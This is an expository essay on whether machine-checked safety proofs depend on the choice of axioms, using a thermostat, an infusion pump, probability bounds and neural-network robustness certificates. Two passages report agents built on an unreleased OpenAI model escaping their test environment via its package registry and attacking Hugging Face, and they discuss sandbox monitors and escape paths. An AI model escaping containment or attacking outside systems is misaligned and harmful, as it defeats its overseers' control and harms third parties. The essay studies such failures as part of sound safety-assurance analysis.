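# Does Verified Safety Depend on the Choice of Logical Foundations?

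## What a verified safety claim says and what it assumes

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or machine meets a stated requirement. Testing samples a system's behaviour, whereas a proof covers every behaviour that the system's mathematical description allows. Because these proofs are long and easy to get wrong, people write them in a proof assistant, which is software such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle/HOL that checks every step. Each proof assistant has a logical foundation, the fixed set of axioms and inference rules used for every statement and proof written in it. These foundations differ from one another, and most differ from the set theory that mathematicians usually cite as the basis of their subject. A safety proof therefore always depends on some foundation, and a different one might have changed what the proof guarantees.

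The question arises for artificial intelligence because some proposals, including those called "guaranteed safe AI", would let powerful systems act only with a machine-checked proof of safety. Everyone who relies on such a system would then also rely on the assumptions behind its proof.

### A thermostat and its proof

A small thermostat program starts with the heater off and reads the temperature in whole degrees once a minute. It switches the heater on below 20, switches it off at 22 or above, and leaves it as it was in between. The safety claim is that the heater is never on above 30 degrees.

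Verification, as Avigad (2020), in *Foundations*, describes it, means writing a mathematical description of the system, writing a mathematical specification of the desired property, and proving that the one meets the other. The description, or model, of the thermostat is a pair: the latest reading and the heater's setting, with a rule for how the pair changes each minute. The specification is a definition of the forbidden event, "heater on and latest reading above 30". Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, write Viol(P, x, s) when program P, run on input x for s steps, has produced a violation. Here x is a list of temperature readings. Anyone can check a single case by running the program for s steps. The safety claim covers all the cases at once:

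∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s)

In words: for every input and every number of steps, no violation.

Running the program cannot establish this, because there is always a longer list of readings to try. The usual proof uses an invariant, a property that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that rules out a violation. For the thermostat, the invariant is "if the heater is on, the latest reading is below 22". It holds at the start because the heater is off. Each step preserves it because the program leaves the heater on only after a reading below 22. It rules out a violation because a reading below 22 cannot be above 30. Induction on the number of steps then proves the claim for runs of any length.

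An engineer types all of this into a proof assistant. The software translates the text into a sparse internal language, and then the kernel, the part that decides whether to accept a proof, checks each inference against the axioms and rules of the foundation. The software around the kernel doesn't need to be reliable. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that if faulty automation produces an invalid proof, the kernel should reject it. The same applies to a proof written by a language model. An accepted proof certifies a conditional, as *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) puts it: the conclusion follows from the theorem's hypotheses, by way of the library and the axioms. Mathlib, the main mathematical library for Lean, uses three axioms on top of Lean's built-in rules.

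### Three ways to be wrong

Suppose the kernel accepts the proof, but one day the heater is on at 35 degrees anyway. The possible explanations are different failures with different remedies, though people tend to lump them together as "the proof was wrong".

The axioms might be inconsistent. A theory, meaning a fixed set of axioms and inference rules, is consistent when it proves no contradiction. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent theory would prove the safety claim even for a thermostat with its comparisons reversed.

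Even if the axioms are fine, the kernel might implement them badly and accept an invalid proof. Kang and Kim point out that bad axioms and a buggy kernel are separate faults, and either can occur without the other. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes using Lean to settle about 22 million implications between algebraic laws. The project had more than fifty contributors who mostly did not know each other, so they had to think hard about what to trust. The paper distinguishes a soundness bug, which lets a user extract a proof of "False" from the kernel itself, from the ordinary case where a user derives "False" from contradictory assumptions they typed in. To protect against bugs, which new axioms would not have helped with, the contributors replayed the finished proofs and ran them through a second checker.

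The remaining possibility is that the specification does not match what anyone meant. Suppose the engineer believes that the sensor reports tenths of a degree, and so defines a violation as "heater on and reading above 300". The sensor actually reports whole degrees and stops at 125, and the model includes that limit. The violation can therefore never occur in the model, so the proof succeeds for any program, including one that never switches the heater off. Only human readers can catch this kind of error. *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification tools for a branch of cryptography, warns that a proof of a misstated theorem passes the kernel "while establishing nothing".

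Of the three, only the consistency question is directly about the choice of axioms. Moving to another proof assistant also changes the kernel, where the foundation matters indirectly. *Are Dependent Types in Set Theory Feasible?* (2026) connects more elaborate foundations with larger kernels, more complex core rules and a record of implementation bugs. Translating a wrong specification faithfully does not correct it.

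All these things belong to the trusted base, which is everything that the proof does not establish but that must be right for a verified claim to hold of the real system. The trusted base also includes the fit between the model and the machine. The thermostat proof is about readings and settings, so the theorem can remain true even if a sensor stuck at 18 or a relay welded shut causes the room to overheat. Kang and Kim give a much larger example. In July 2026, agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model left their test environment through its package registry and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The tests of that environment had treated the registry as a channel for fetching packages, but the deployed registry would also send requests to servers on the agents' behalf. There was no safety proof in this case, but Kang and Kim argue that a proof about the model of the environment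 behind those tests would have been valid and the agents would still have escaped.

### The form of the claim

How much a claim requires of its axioms depends mostly on its logical form, and nearly all the claims people want to verify about software take one of three forms.

| Form | General shape | Example | What a single finite run can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Π1 | Every number passes a check that a computer can run | The heater is never on above 30 degrees | Refute the claim, never prove it |
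| Σ1 | Some number passes such a check | The thermostat's self-test halts on this input | Prove the claim, never refute it |
| Π2 | For every input there is some number that passes such a check | The self-test halts on every input | Neither |

The letters come from an old notation in which "for all" was written as a product and "there is" as a sum, and the subscript counts the alternating blocks of these phrases. The thermostat claim has two "for alls" in a row, one over inputs and one over steps, but they count as one block because a single number can encode a pair, or even a whole list of readings.

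A true Σ1 claim has a witness. If the self-test halts after 412 steps, the number 412 is the witness, and anyone can check it by running the program. A witness is a simple kind of certificate, which is a finite object that a simple program can check. Proofs and invariants are also certificates. A true Π1 claim has no such witness, because a violation would appear in some run, but no run can show that violations never occur. Observation cannot even refute a Π2 claim, because a self-test that has run for a year without halting may still halt.

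Real computers have finite memory, so in principle one could check every state a system can be in. A thermostat with a 12-bit reading and one bit for the heater has 8,192 possible states, which a laptop can check quickly. Kang and Kim accept this point but argue that it doesn't help in practice with large systems, because a machine with n bits of memory has up to 2ⁿ states, and no one can list them all when n is in the billions. A safety argument for a large system therefore has to cover the states without visiting each one, just as if there were infinitely many.

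### What a theory can prove

The relevant theories vary in strength. Peano arithmetic (PA) has axioms for zero, successor, addition, multiplication and induction. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC) is far stronger and is enough for almost all ordinary mathematics.

Avigad sorts the foundations of proof assistants into three families. In set theory, which Mizar and Metamath use, every object is a set, and the axioms give ways to build sets from other sets. Higher-order logic, or simple type theory, gives every object a type, such as "number" or "function from numbers to numbers", and permits statements about all functions and all properties of a type. Isabelle/HOL and HOL Light use it. Dependent type theory, which Lean and Rocq use, lets types depend on objects, so that "list of length n" is a type for each number n, and it is also a programming language. *From Solvers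 to Research* (2026) still uses much the same classification, with a few systems that fit none of the three families.

Two theorems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 limit the logical foundations of every proof assistant. The first incompleteness theorem, as formulated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, is that any consistent theory that can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic leaves some statement neither provable nor refutable. Logicians call such a statement independent of the theory. The second theorem is that no such theory can prove its own consistency. Both apply only to theories whose axioms a computer can recognise, a condition that every proof assistant's theory must meet.

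Gödel's undecided sentence is a Π1 statement, like the thermostat claim. "PA is consistent" is also Π1, since it means that a program searching for a contradiction in PA never finds one. So a true safety claim can in principle be independent of a given theory. But another theory may prove it, and independence seems to be rare outside logic. Apart from theorems that logicians devised for the purpose, Avigad knew of no published theorem that can be stated naturally in the language of primitive recursive arithmetic, a theory even weaker than PA, but not proved in that theory. The thermostat claim needs only one easy induction, well within what these theories allow.

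When a theory can't prove a statement, a stronger theory sometimes can. Second-order arithmetic, which adds sets of numbers to PA, proves PA consistent; third-order arithmetic does the same for second-order arithmetic, and so on. Consistency strength ranks theories by which of them can prove which others consistent. *HOL in HOL* (Benzmüller and Kirchner, 2026) gives a machine-checked example. Isabelle/HOL proves higher-order logic consistent as long as that logic has no axiom of infinity, and a model with a single individual is enough for the proof. With an axiom of infinity, the logic can express arithmetic and Gödel's second theorem applies, so Benzmüller and Kirchner have to add to Isabelle/HOL the assumption that a large enough universe of sets exists.

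The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Independence and Large Cardinals* orders theories by a measure closely related to this ranking, whether one theory can translate and prove all the theorems of another. Under mild assumptions, a theory higher in this order proves every Π1 statement that a lower one proves, including safety claims of the form "this never happens", and it may prove more. The theories that arise in ordinary mathematical work, as opposed to those that logicians build as curiosities, all seem to fall into a single line under this order.

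Many changes of axioms do not make a theory stronger. An added axiom is conservative for a given kind of statement when it yields no new theorems of that kind, and the enlarged theory is then called a conservative extension of the old one. Definitions are the most familiar example, since a new name for an old object proves nothing new about the old objects. Von Neumann–Bernays–Gödel set theory adds "classes", collections too large to be sets, and is conservative over ZFC for all statements about sets. Morse–Kelley set theory uses classes more freely and does prove new things about sets. The continuum hypothesis, a conjecture about the possible sizes of sets of real numbers, is independent of ZFC, but adding it or its negation to ZFC yields no new Π1 theorems, so accepting or rejecting it does not change which thermostats are provably safe. Reverse mathematics, which the Stanford Encyclopedia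 of Philosophy (2024) introduces at length, studies which axioms a particular theorem needs, typically by deriving the axioms from the theorem over a weak base theory.

If a theory proves a Π1 claim, the theory's consistency is enough to ensure that the claim is true, because a real violation would itself be provable and would contradict the proof. Consistency is not enough for a claim that a program halts. For example, if PA is consistent, then by Gödel's second theorem it remains consistent when we add the axiom "PA is inconsistent". But the extended theory proves that the program searching for a contradiction in PA will eventually halt, when in fact that program runs forever. The extended theory lacks Σ1-soundness, the property that every Σ1 statement it proves is true. Someone who relies on a proof that a shutdown routine finishes therefore has to believe more about the axioms than someone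 who relies on a proof that the heater is never on above 30 degrees.

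## A program that must never do a forbidden thing

Some hospital patients can press a button to get painkiller from a pump. The pump's program must never deliver two doses less than ten minutes apart, however often the patient presses. The claim that it never does has the same Π1 form as the claim about the thermostat, and proving it requires only very weak axioms.

### An invariant that needs strengthening

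The program keeps a countdown k, which starts at 0, and reads the button once a minute. If k is above 0, the program subtracts one from it and delivers nothing. If k is 0 and the patient is pressing, it delivers a dose and sets k to 9. If k is 0 and nobody is pressing, nothing happens. An input x is a list of yes-or-no entries, one per minute, with "no" for every minute after the list runs out. Viol(P, x, s) holds when the program P, run on x for s minutes, has delivered two doses less than ten minutes apart. The safety claim is again

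∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s)

The induction fails with the most obvious invariant, which is the claim itself: no two doses so far have come less than ten minutes apart. This invariant holds at the start and rules out a violation, but a single step can break it. Suppose the last dose came two minutes ago and the countdown is already at 0. The invariant still holds, but a press would produce a second dose only three minutes after the first. The invariant doesn't exclude this state, although the real pump never reaches it.

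The proof still needs a link between the countdown and the clock. Let m be the number of minutes since the last dose. The stronger invariant adds that, once there has been a dose, k + m is at least 9. Right after a dose, k is 9 and m is 0. During the countdown, each minute takes one from k and adds one to m, so the sum stays the same. When k is 0 and nobody presses, m grows and k doesn't change. If a press produces a dose, k was 0 a minute earlier, so m was at least 9 then, and the new dose comes at least ten minutes after the old one. Every step preserves the invariant, so the safety claim holds for all runs by induction on the number of minutes. Much of the work in verifying real software is finding stronger invariants like this one.

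The proof uses induction only for a property that a computer can check in any given state, and primitive recursive arithmetic is enough for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that theory has the basic axioms for successor, addition and multiplication, axioms that define every primitive recursive function (roughly, every function that a program can compute with loops whose number of rounds is fixed before they start), and induction only for formulas without quantifiers. Lean, Rocq and Isabelle/HOL all contain at least that much arithmetic, so an engineer can prove this theorem in any of them.

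No amount of testing would give the same guarantee. Kang and Kim consider a procedure that picks test inputs in any computable way, perhaps with a trained model, and stops by any computable rule. They assume that some program violates the specification, and that running a harmless computation first neither causes a violation nor prevents a later one. Then the procedure reports "no violation found" for infinitely many unsafe programs. If it missed only finitely many, adding a table of those programs would let it sort every program correctly into safe and unsafe. That is impossible, because Alan Turing proved that no program can decide which programs halt. His theorem concerns a single method for all programs, so it doesn't stop anyone from proving that a particular pump is safe.

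### Why consistency is enough

If a consistent theory T contains Robinson arithmetic and proves the pump's safety claim, then the claim is true. Robinson arithmetic is a very weak theory, with seven axioms about successor, addition and multiplication, and no induction. Kang and Kim give the following argument.

1. Suppose the claim is false. Then there are a particular list of presses x₀ and a particular number of minutes s₀ for which Viol(P, x₀, s₀) is true.
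2. This violation is a finite computation. It might last 40 minutes, with doses at minutes 31 and 36, and each line of its record follows from the line before by arithmetic on specific numbers.
3. Robinson arithmetic can verify any such computation. For example, it proves 2 + 1 = 3 from the axioms x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y), where S means "the next number after": 2 + 1 is 2 + S0, which equals S(2 + 0), which is S2, or 3. Longer calculations only take more steps. So T proves Viol(P, x₀, s₀).
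4. T also proves that no x and s give a violation, and therefore proves ¬Viol(P, x₀, s₀).
5. T has now proved a statement and its negation, so T is inconsistent.

So if T is consistent, no such x₀ and s₀ exist, and the pump is safe. Apart from consistency, the argument assumes nothing about T's other axioms. They may concern enormous infinite sets and even be false of those sets, but T's conclusion about the pump will still be true. T can also be a set theory or type theory instead of a theory of numbers, as long as it can translate Robinson arithmetic into its own terms and prove the translated axioms.

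This reasoning comes from the 1920s, when the German mathematician David Hilbert wanted to justify the use of infinite objects in mathematics. He planned to prove, by elementary "finitary" methods, that theories about such objects are consistent. Hermann Weyl, his former student, objected that consistency is no reason to believe that a theory is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*, Hilbert's later papers suggest a reply. He separated "real" statements, which a calculation can check, from "ideal" ones, and a consistency proof was supposed to show that any real statement proved by ideal means is true.

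Zach (2007), in *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*, traces the extension from single calculations to general claims to a passage Hilbert published in 1928. The version in that passage works with any consistency proof, whereas a later one by Hilbert's collaborator Paul Bernays depended on the details of a particular proof. Georg Kreisel drew attention to the 1928 version from 1960 on. Zach adds that Hilbert never clearly set out the result about general claims as an aim of his programme.

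Gödel's second theorem then ruled out most of the plan, since almost everyone now accepts that PA's consistency has no finitary proof. Gerhard Gentzen did prove PA consistent in 1936, but he had to use a form of induction that PA cannot justify, along an ordering much longer than that of the natural numbers. So whoever relies on a safety proof has to assume that the theory is consistent, or prove it in another theory whose consistency must also be assumed. The argument from consistency to truth still holds, and it is the part of the plan that matters for a Π1 safety claim.

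### When two theories disagree

Suppose one theory proves that the pump is safe and another proves that some list of presses causes a violation. If both are consistent, the pump is safe by the argument above, however natural or well supported the other theory's axioms look. The other theory has proved a false Σ1 statement, which a consistent theory can do.

Running the program can settle the dispute only if there is a real violation, meaning a list of presses that makes the program do the forbidden thing. Anyone could run that list, and the result would show that the first theory is inconsistent. If no such list exists, despite the second theory's proof, a search for one will go on forever.

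Disagreements like this should be rare. They require a theory that is consistent but not Σ1-sound, and as far as anyone knows, no theory in ordinary mathematical use is like that. Much more often, one theory proves a safety claim that a weaker theory can neither prove nor refute, so the weaker theory gives no reason to doubt the proof.

### Claims that something will happen

The earlier example of a consistent theory that is wrong about halting was PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". Let M be the program that searches for a contradiction in PA and halts if it finds one. The added axiom then means "M halts".

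If the enlarged theory were inconsistent, PA alone would refute the new axiom, and so prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, PA can't do that unless it is inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, the enlarged theory is too, and it proves that M halts even though M runs forever.

For each particular number n, the enlarged theory proves that M has not halted after n steps, because Robinson arithmetic can prove this. The theory also proves that M halts after some number of steps. No contradiction follows, because a proof is finite and can use only finitely many of the facts about particular numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a structure satisfying such axioms has further "infinite" numbers after all the ordinary ones. In this structure, M halts at one of the infinite numbers.

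Suppose the pump has a shutdown routine that first runs M and then cuts the power. The enlarged theory proves that the routine cuts the power, but the power stays on. Trusting a proof that a program eventually does something requires a Σ1-sound theory, meaning one in which every provable Σ1 statement is true.

Σ1-soundness is also enough for the Π2 claim that a routine halts on every input. If a theory proves ∀x ∃s Halt(P, x, s), where Halt(P, x, s) means that P halts on x within s steps, then for each input x₀ it proves the Σ1 statement ∃s Halt(P, x₀, s). Σ1-soundness makes each of these statements true, so P halts on every input. Someone who thinks the axioms of PA are true of the natural numbers already accepts that PA is Σ1-sound, so the extra assumption makes little practical difference there. It is still an extra assumption, and Kang and Kim note that it carries over to Lean, where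 a Π1 theorem depends on the consistency of Lean's type theory, while other theorems depend on its soundness.

Engineers can often avoid the issue by setting a deadline. "The shutdown routine halts within 10,000 steps on every input" is a Π1 claim, since a computer can check any single input by running the routine for 10,000 steps. The same holds for a deadline that depends on the input, such as the square of the input's length. A claim with a deadline is also more useful to a hospital, which needs to know how long a pump could take to switch off.

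The verification literature usually draws the same distinction. Kang and Kim quote Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider, who define a safety property as one whose violation happens at an identifiable point in a run and cannot be undone. There is such a point for "the power is still on after 10,000 steps" but not for "the power never goes off".

### Bounds on the probability of harm

For many real systems, nobody can promise that harm is impossible, so people want to claim instead that its probability is at most some small number ε, say one in a million. The logical form of this claim depends on how one can calculate the probability.

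Call a probability p computable if there is a program that, given any n, outputs a fraction qₙ within 2⁻ⁿ of p. Take ε to be a fraction too. Then p ≤ ε holds exactly when

qₙ ≤ ε + 2⁻ⁿ for every n

If p is at most ε, then qₙ never exceeds ε by more than the allowed error. If p is larger than ε, a precise enough approximation will exceed ε by more than that error. Each comparison is between two fractions, so a computer can carry it out, and "the probability of harm is at most ε" is therefore a Π1 claim. Trusting a proof of it requires only that the axioms be consistent, as with "the pump never delivers two doses too close together".

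The strict inequality p < ε holds exactly when

qₙ < ε − 2⁻ⁿ for some n

The claim that p < ε is Σ1. The number n is its witness, because one sufficiently precise calculation establishes the claim. A theory that is consistent but not Σ1-sound could in principle prove the claim when it is false. But a theory that proves p < ε also proves p ≤ ε, and consistency is enough to guarantee that p ≤ ε is true. The proved claim can therefore be false only if p equals ε exactly, which is unlikely to matter to anyone in practice.

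If a program can run indefinitely, its total probability of ever committing a violation may not be computable. Let pₛ be the probability of a violation within s steps. If the program's only randomness is coin flips and its input is fixed, we can calculate pₛ by counting outcomes. The total probability is at most ε exactly when pₛ ≤ ε for every s, so the claim that ε bounds the total is still Π1.

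For example, suppose a program flips two coins in each round. Two heads cause a violation, two tails lead to another round, and anything else ends the run safely. The probability of a violation is 1/4 after one round, 5/16 after two and 21/64 after three, and it approaches 1/3. The total probability is therefore at most 1/3 but not less than 1/3, even though the probability is below 1/3 after any finite number of rounds. A strict bound on the total requires a fraction r below ε such that pₛ ≤ r for all s. This condition has two alternating quantifiers and is neither Π1 nor Σ1 in form. A designer choosing between "at most one in a million" and "less than one in a million" should therefore choose the first, which is practically equivalent and requires less of the axioms.

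These proofs concern the probability in a mathematical model. Kang and Kim stress that axioms and definitions do not fix the true probability of an event in the world, so no proof checker can confirm it. If the model assumes that sensor faults are independent and a single cold night causes ten of them, the bound is still a theorem, but the hospital's real risk may exceed it.

### Which axioms about sets can matter

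The axiom of choice lets one pick an element from each of infinitely many sets at once, without a rule for picking. Mathematicians once argued bitterly about it, but the safety of a pump doesn't depend on whether the axiom is accepted, because of a construction that Gödel published in 1938.

Gödel showed how to define a smaller universe inside any universe of sets that satisfies ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. He built it in stages, adding at each stage only the sets whose members a formula can pick out from the sets already built. These constructible sets satisfy ZF, the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis. The two universes have the same natural numbers, with the same sums and products, so an arithmetical claim, which quantifies only over natural numbers, is true in both or false in both.

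If ZFC with the continuum hypothesis proves the pump safe, then the claim holds among the constructible sets, so it also holds in the universe around them. This is true of every universe that satisfies ZF, so by Gödel's completeness theorem, ZF alone proves the claim. Choice and the continuum hypothesis may have made the original proof shorter or easier to find, but they were not necessary.

Assuming that the continuum hypothesis is false is equally harmless. In 1963 Paul Cohen invented forcing, a method that enlarges a universe of sets instead of shrinking it. Forcing can add enough new sets of numbers to make the continuum hypothesis fail, but it adds no new natural numbers, so arithmetical claims again keep their truth values. These results apply to termination and the probability bounds above as well as to Π1 claims. In 1961 Joseph Shoenfield extended the comparison with the constructible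 sets to many claims about infinite sequences, including "for every endless sequence of presses in which the patient keeps pressing, the pump keeps delivering".

This argument is about set theory, where removing the axiom of choice leaves the rest of the logic unchanged. The proof assistant Lean, however, derives the law of excluded middle ("every statement is either true or false") from its choice axiom, so removing that axiom from Lean changes more than removing choice from ZFC does.

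Large cardinal axioms, by contrast, do add Π1 theorems. They assert that certain very large infinite sets exist, and *The Landscape of Large Cardinals* (Srivastava, 2022) defines a large cardinal as one whose existence is enough to prove ZFC consistent. "ZFC is consistent" is a Π1 statement that ZFC cannot prove if it is consistent, so every such axiom yields at least one new Π1 theorem. The standard first example is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a size so large that it cannot be reached from below by taking sets of all subsets or by combining fewer, smaller sets. The sets below that point in the hierarchy satisfy all the axioms of ZFC by themselves. Contradictory axioms cannot all hold, so ZFC must be consistent if such a cardinal exists.

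The earlier argument fails here because it needs a way to turn any universe into one where the new axiom holds, without changing the numbers. Gödel and Cohen did this for the continuum hypothesis and its negation. If ZFC is consistent, nobody can do it for inaccessible cardinals, because such a method would let ZFC prove its own consistency.

An axiom can have this effect without mentioning huge sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the statement that all "projective" sets of real numbers (those definable in a certain way from simple sets) have a well-defined size. Saharon Shelah proved in 1984 that adding this statement to ZFC makes it possible to prove that ZFC is consistent, whereas adding its negation gives no extra strength. According to the encyclopedia, the known questions of set theory all behave either like the continuum hypothesis, where neither answer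 adds strength, or like this one, where exactly one answer does.

So to find out whether a new axiom could affect which programs are provably safe, an engineer should ask whether it increases consistency strength. A stronger axiom may settle a true safety claim that ZFC leaves open, but it also requires a stronger assumption of consistency. There is no reason to make that stronger assumption for the pump.

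### Where the risk goes after a proof

Kang and Kim list four conditions that a safety proof depends on but does not establish. The verifier must be sound, meaning that it accepts only real proofs in the theory. The theory must be consistent. The mathematical definitions must capture what people mean by safety, and the model must fit the deployed system.

The first two conditions are themselves Π1 statements. "The verifier never accepts a non-proof" is a safety claim about a program, and people can support it by checking proofs again with independent software, by proving the verifier correct in a further theory, or by keeping its kernel small enough for humans to read. These checks are needed because kernels do contain errors. A stronger theory can prove consistency, but then its own consistency is in question, and so on without end. Kang and Kim still think it is better to rely on a proof.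 Without one, each new program brings a new Π1 statement that only tests support, whereas a user with a proof relies on the consistency of a single theory, which logicians have studied for a century and on which every other proof in that theory also depends.

This seems right, although their vocabulary makes it sound simpler than it is. They define assurance only by whether a proof is available, so it has no degrees. Confidence in the four conditions can still be higher or lower, and a proof in PA checked by three independent programs deserves more confidence than a proof from an exotic axiom checked by one. For a Π1 claim like the pump's, the consistency of the theory is probably the least worrying of the four conditions.

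A stronger theory could not prove the other two conditions, because they are not mathematical statements. People have to read the definition of Viol and judge whether it is the right one. A careful reader of the pump's definition would notice that it limits the spacing of doses but not their size, so it would allow a program to deliver a lethal amount every ten minutes.

The match between model and machine is the hardest part to reuse across projects, because it has to be checked for each deployed system, and an adversary may also be looking for mismatches. Kang and Kim attribute the July 2026 sandbox escape to a failure of this kind. Putting an unverified program inside a monitor that blocks forbidden actions does not help by itself, because someone must then prove that every path out of the sandbox passes through the monitor. That claim is again Π1 unless the paths are few enough to list.

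In the pump's model, the program starts only once, with the countdown at 0. Suppose a nurse changes the battery two minutes after a dose and the program restarts. The countdown is at 0 again, so the pump delivers a second dose when the patient presses the button. The theorem remains true because the model doesn't include restarts.

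## A robustness certificate for a neural network

The proof about the pump's countdown uses the same whole-number arithmetic as the program. Proofs about neural networks usually assume real-number arithmetic, although the chips that run the networks round the result of almost every operation. Replacing real numbers with rounded ones can change the verdict on a typical network, which does not depend on the choice of axioms about sets.

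A neural network turns a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, into a list of scores, one for each possible label. The highest score decides the label. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies earlier values by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant, and usually applies a simple function to the sum. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit: ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The weights come from training on examples, so there are no written rules to read through, and changes too small for a person to notice can alter the label. A robustness certificate rules this out around a particular image x₀:

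for every x, if no pixel of x differs from x₀ by more than ε, then x has the same label as x₀

The claim covers infinitely many images, all of them near x₀. It does not establish how often the network will be right about new images, which is a separate, statistical question.

### Bounds for two neurons

A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show how verifiers work:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

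Suppose the output must not exceed 1.5 when x is between −2 and 2. Interval bound propagation is a quick method that computes lower and upper bounds for each value in the network. ReLU(x) lies in [0, 2]. Since x − 1 lies in [−3, 1], ReLU(x − 1) lies in [0, 1]. The output, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), therefore lies in [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2]. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the claim. An output of 2 would need x = 2 in the first neuron and x ≤ 1 in the second, and the intervals do not record that both neurons receive the same x.

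Splitting into cases gives the exact answer.

| x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1) | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | x | 0 | x |
| 1 to 2 | x | x − 1 | 1 |

The exact range is [0, 1], so the claim holds. Splitting only works here because the table keeps the expressions x and x − 1, whose x terms cancel in the last row. Plain intervals on that row would still give [1, 2] − [0, 1] = [0, 2]. The best verifiers combine splitting with keeping expressions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, α,β-CROWN, which bounds neurons by linear expressions and splits a problem further wherever the bounds are too loose.

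A network with n ReLU neurons can have up to 2ⁿ cases, and the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on all networks. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions, have only 300 neurons each. The original checks on them took from seconds to days, and some did not finish.

### Why the axioms about sets drop out

A robustness claim for a ReLU network with rational weights is a sentence of linear real arithmetic, which means it contains only real variables, fractions, addition, multiplication by fixed fractions, comparisons and logical words. For example, b = ReLU(a) becomes "a > 0 and b = a, or a ≤ 0 and b = 0". Trained weights are always rational because a computer stores each one as a fraction whose denominator is a power of two.

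*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) gives the condition as (b = a ↔ a > 0) ∧ (b = 0 ↔ a ≤ 0). If a is exactly 0, no b satisfies this formula, so a verifier that used it literally would miss any violation in which a neuron's input is 0. The error is easy to fix and the paper's theorems still hold, but a proof checker would not have caught it.

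Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every sentence of this kind, even if it also contains products of variables. Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026), in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, state the result in terms of the axioms of a real closed field, which are the usual rules for ordered arithmetic plus a square root for every positive number and a root for every polynomial of odd degree. For each sentence, the axioms prove either the sentence or its negation. ZFC, Lean, Rocq and Isabelle/HOL can all prove that the classical real numbers satisfy these axioms, so they can all prove the same verdict on a given ReLU network. If one of them also proved the opposite verdict, it would be inconsistent.

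As written, the claim begins with "for every real x", so it is not in Π1 form, which covers only claims about natural numbers. But a single calculation that is sure to finish can prove or refute it, so it needs even less from the axioms than the pump's safety claim does. A large cardinal axiom can't settle any more of these claims, because such calculations already settle them all.

The certificate can also be simple. Suppose f(x) exceeds 1.5 in the middle row of the table. Then x ≥ 1.5, but the row also requires x ≤ 1, or −x ≥ −1. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≥ 0.5, which is false. By Farkas's lemma, any finite set of linear inequalities with no solution can be multiplied by non-negative numbers and added to give a plainly false statement like this one. These multipliers are the certificate. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes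 a checker that does the sum in exact fractions, so rounding errors in the program that found the multipliers cannot affect the result. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the certificate for a whole network as a tree of cases with a list of multipliers at the end of each branch. Each branch is easy to check, but the size of the tree may grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

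The proof needs more care in constructive mathematics, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false. A real number is given there as a sequence of approximations, and no general method decides whether x ≤ 0 or x > 0, because approximations that keep shrinking towards 0 may never settle on one side. The case table is therefore not a valid constructive proof for every real x. It is valid for rational x, and the inequality f(x) ≤ 1 extends to all real numbers because both sides are continuous. The classical and constructive ranges of f therefore agree. However, a constructive system won't provide a function that picks a label for every list of real scores, since that would require deciding whether two scores are equal. The certificate should instead be about the difference between scores, which avoids this problem.

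### Sigmoid, softmax and Schanuel's conjecture

Some networks use smooth functions instead of ReLU, such as the sigmoid function σ(x) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ). Softmax replaces each score with its exponential divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. A verifier can ignore softmax at the end of a classifier, because it leaves the scores in the same order, but has to account for it in language models, which also use it in their middle layers.

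Tarski asked whether his result still holds once the exponential function is added to real arithmetic. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that it does if the real version of Schanuel's conjecture is true. The conjecture concerns any n real numbers for which no sum of rational multiples is 0 unless every multiple is 0. It states that among these numbers and their exponentials, at least n are algebraically independent, meaning that they satisfy no nonzero polynomial equation with rational coefficients. Applied to 1 and e, for example, it implies that e and eᵉ are algebraically independent. An algorithm needs something like this because it must recognise when an expression is exactly 0, and approximations, however close, can only show that an expression is not 0. *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (2026) still describes the conjecture for complex numbers as "widely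 open".

Isac and colleagues connect Tarski's question to networks in both directions. An algorithm for real arithmetic with exponentials would also decide claims about sigmoid networks, because y = σ(x) means the same as (eˣ + 1)·y = eˣ. For the converse, they build the logarithm out of activation functions. When 0 < x < 1,

σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(1 + x) = ln x

where tanh is another common smooth activation function. Once logarithms are available, so is multiplication, since ln(ab) = ln a + ln b for positive numbers. The construction also needs the less common activation function ln(ReLU(x) + 1), so it does not show that networks with only sigmoids are as hard as Tarski's problem.

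Berarducci and Gallinaro show that if the real version of the conjecture is true, every true sentence about real numbers and exponentials follows from a simple set of axioms. These axioms concern least upper bounds and the fact that the exponential function is its own derivative, and any foundation with ordinary calculus can prove them. So all foundations of that strength would again agree on every network of this kind. Without the conjecture, nobody has ruled out that they disagree on some networks.

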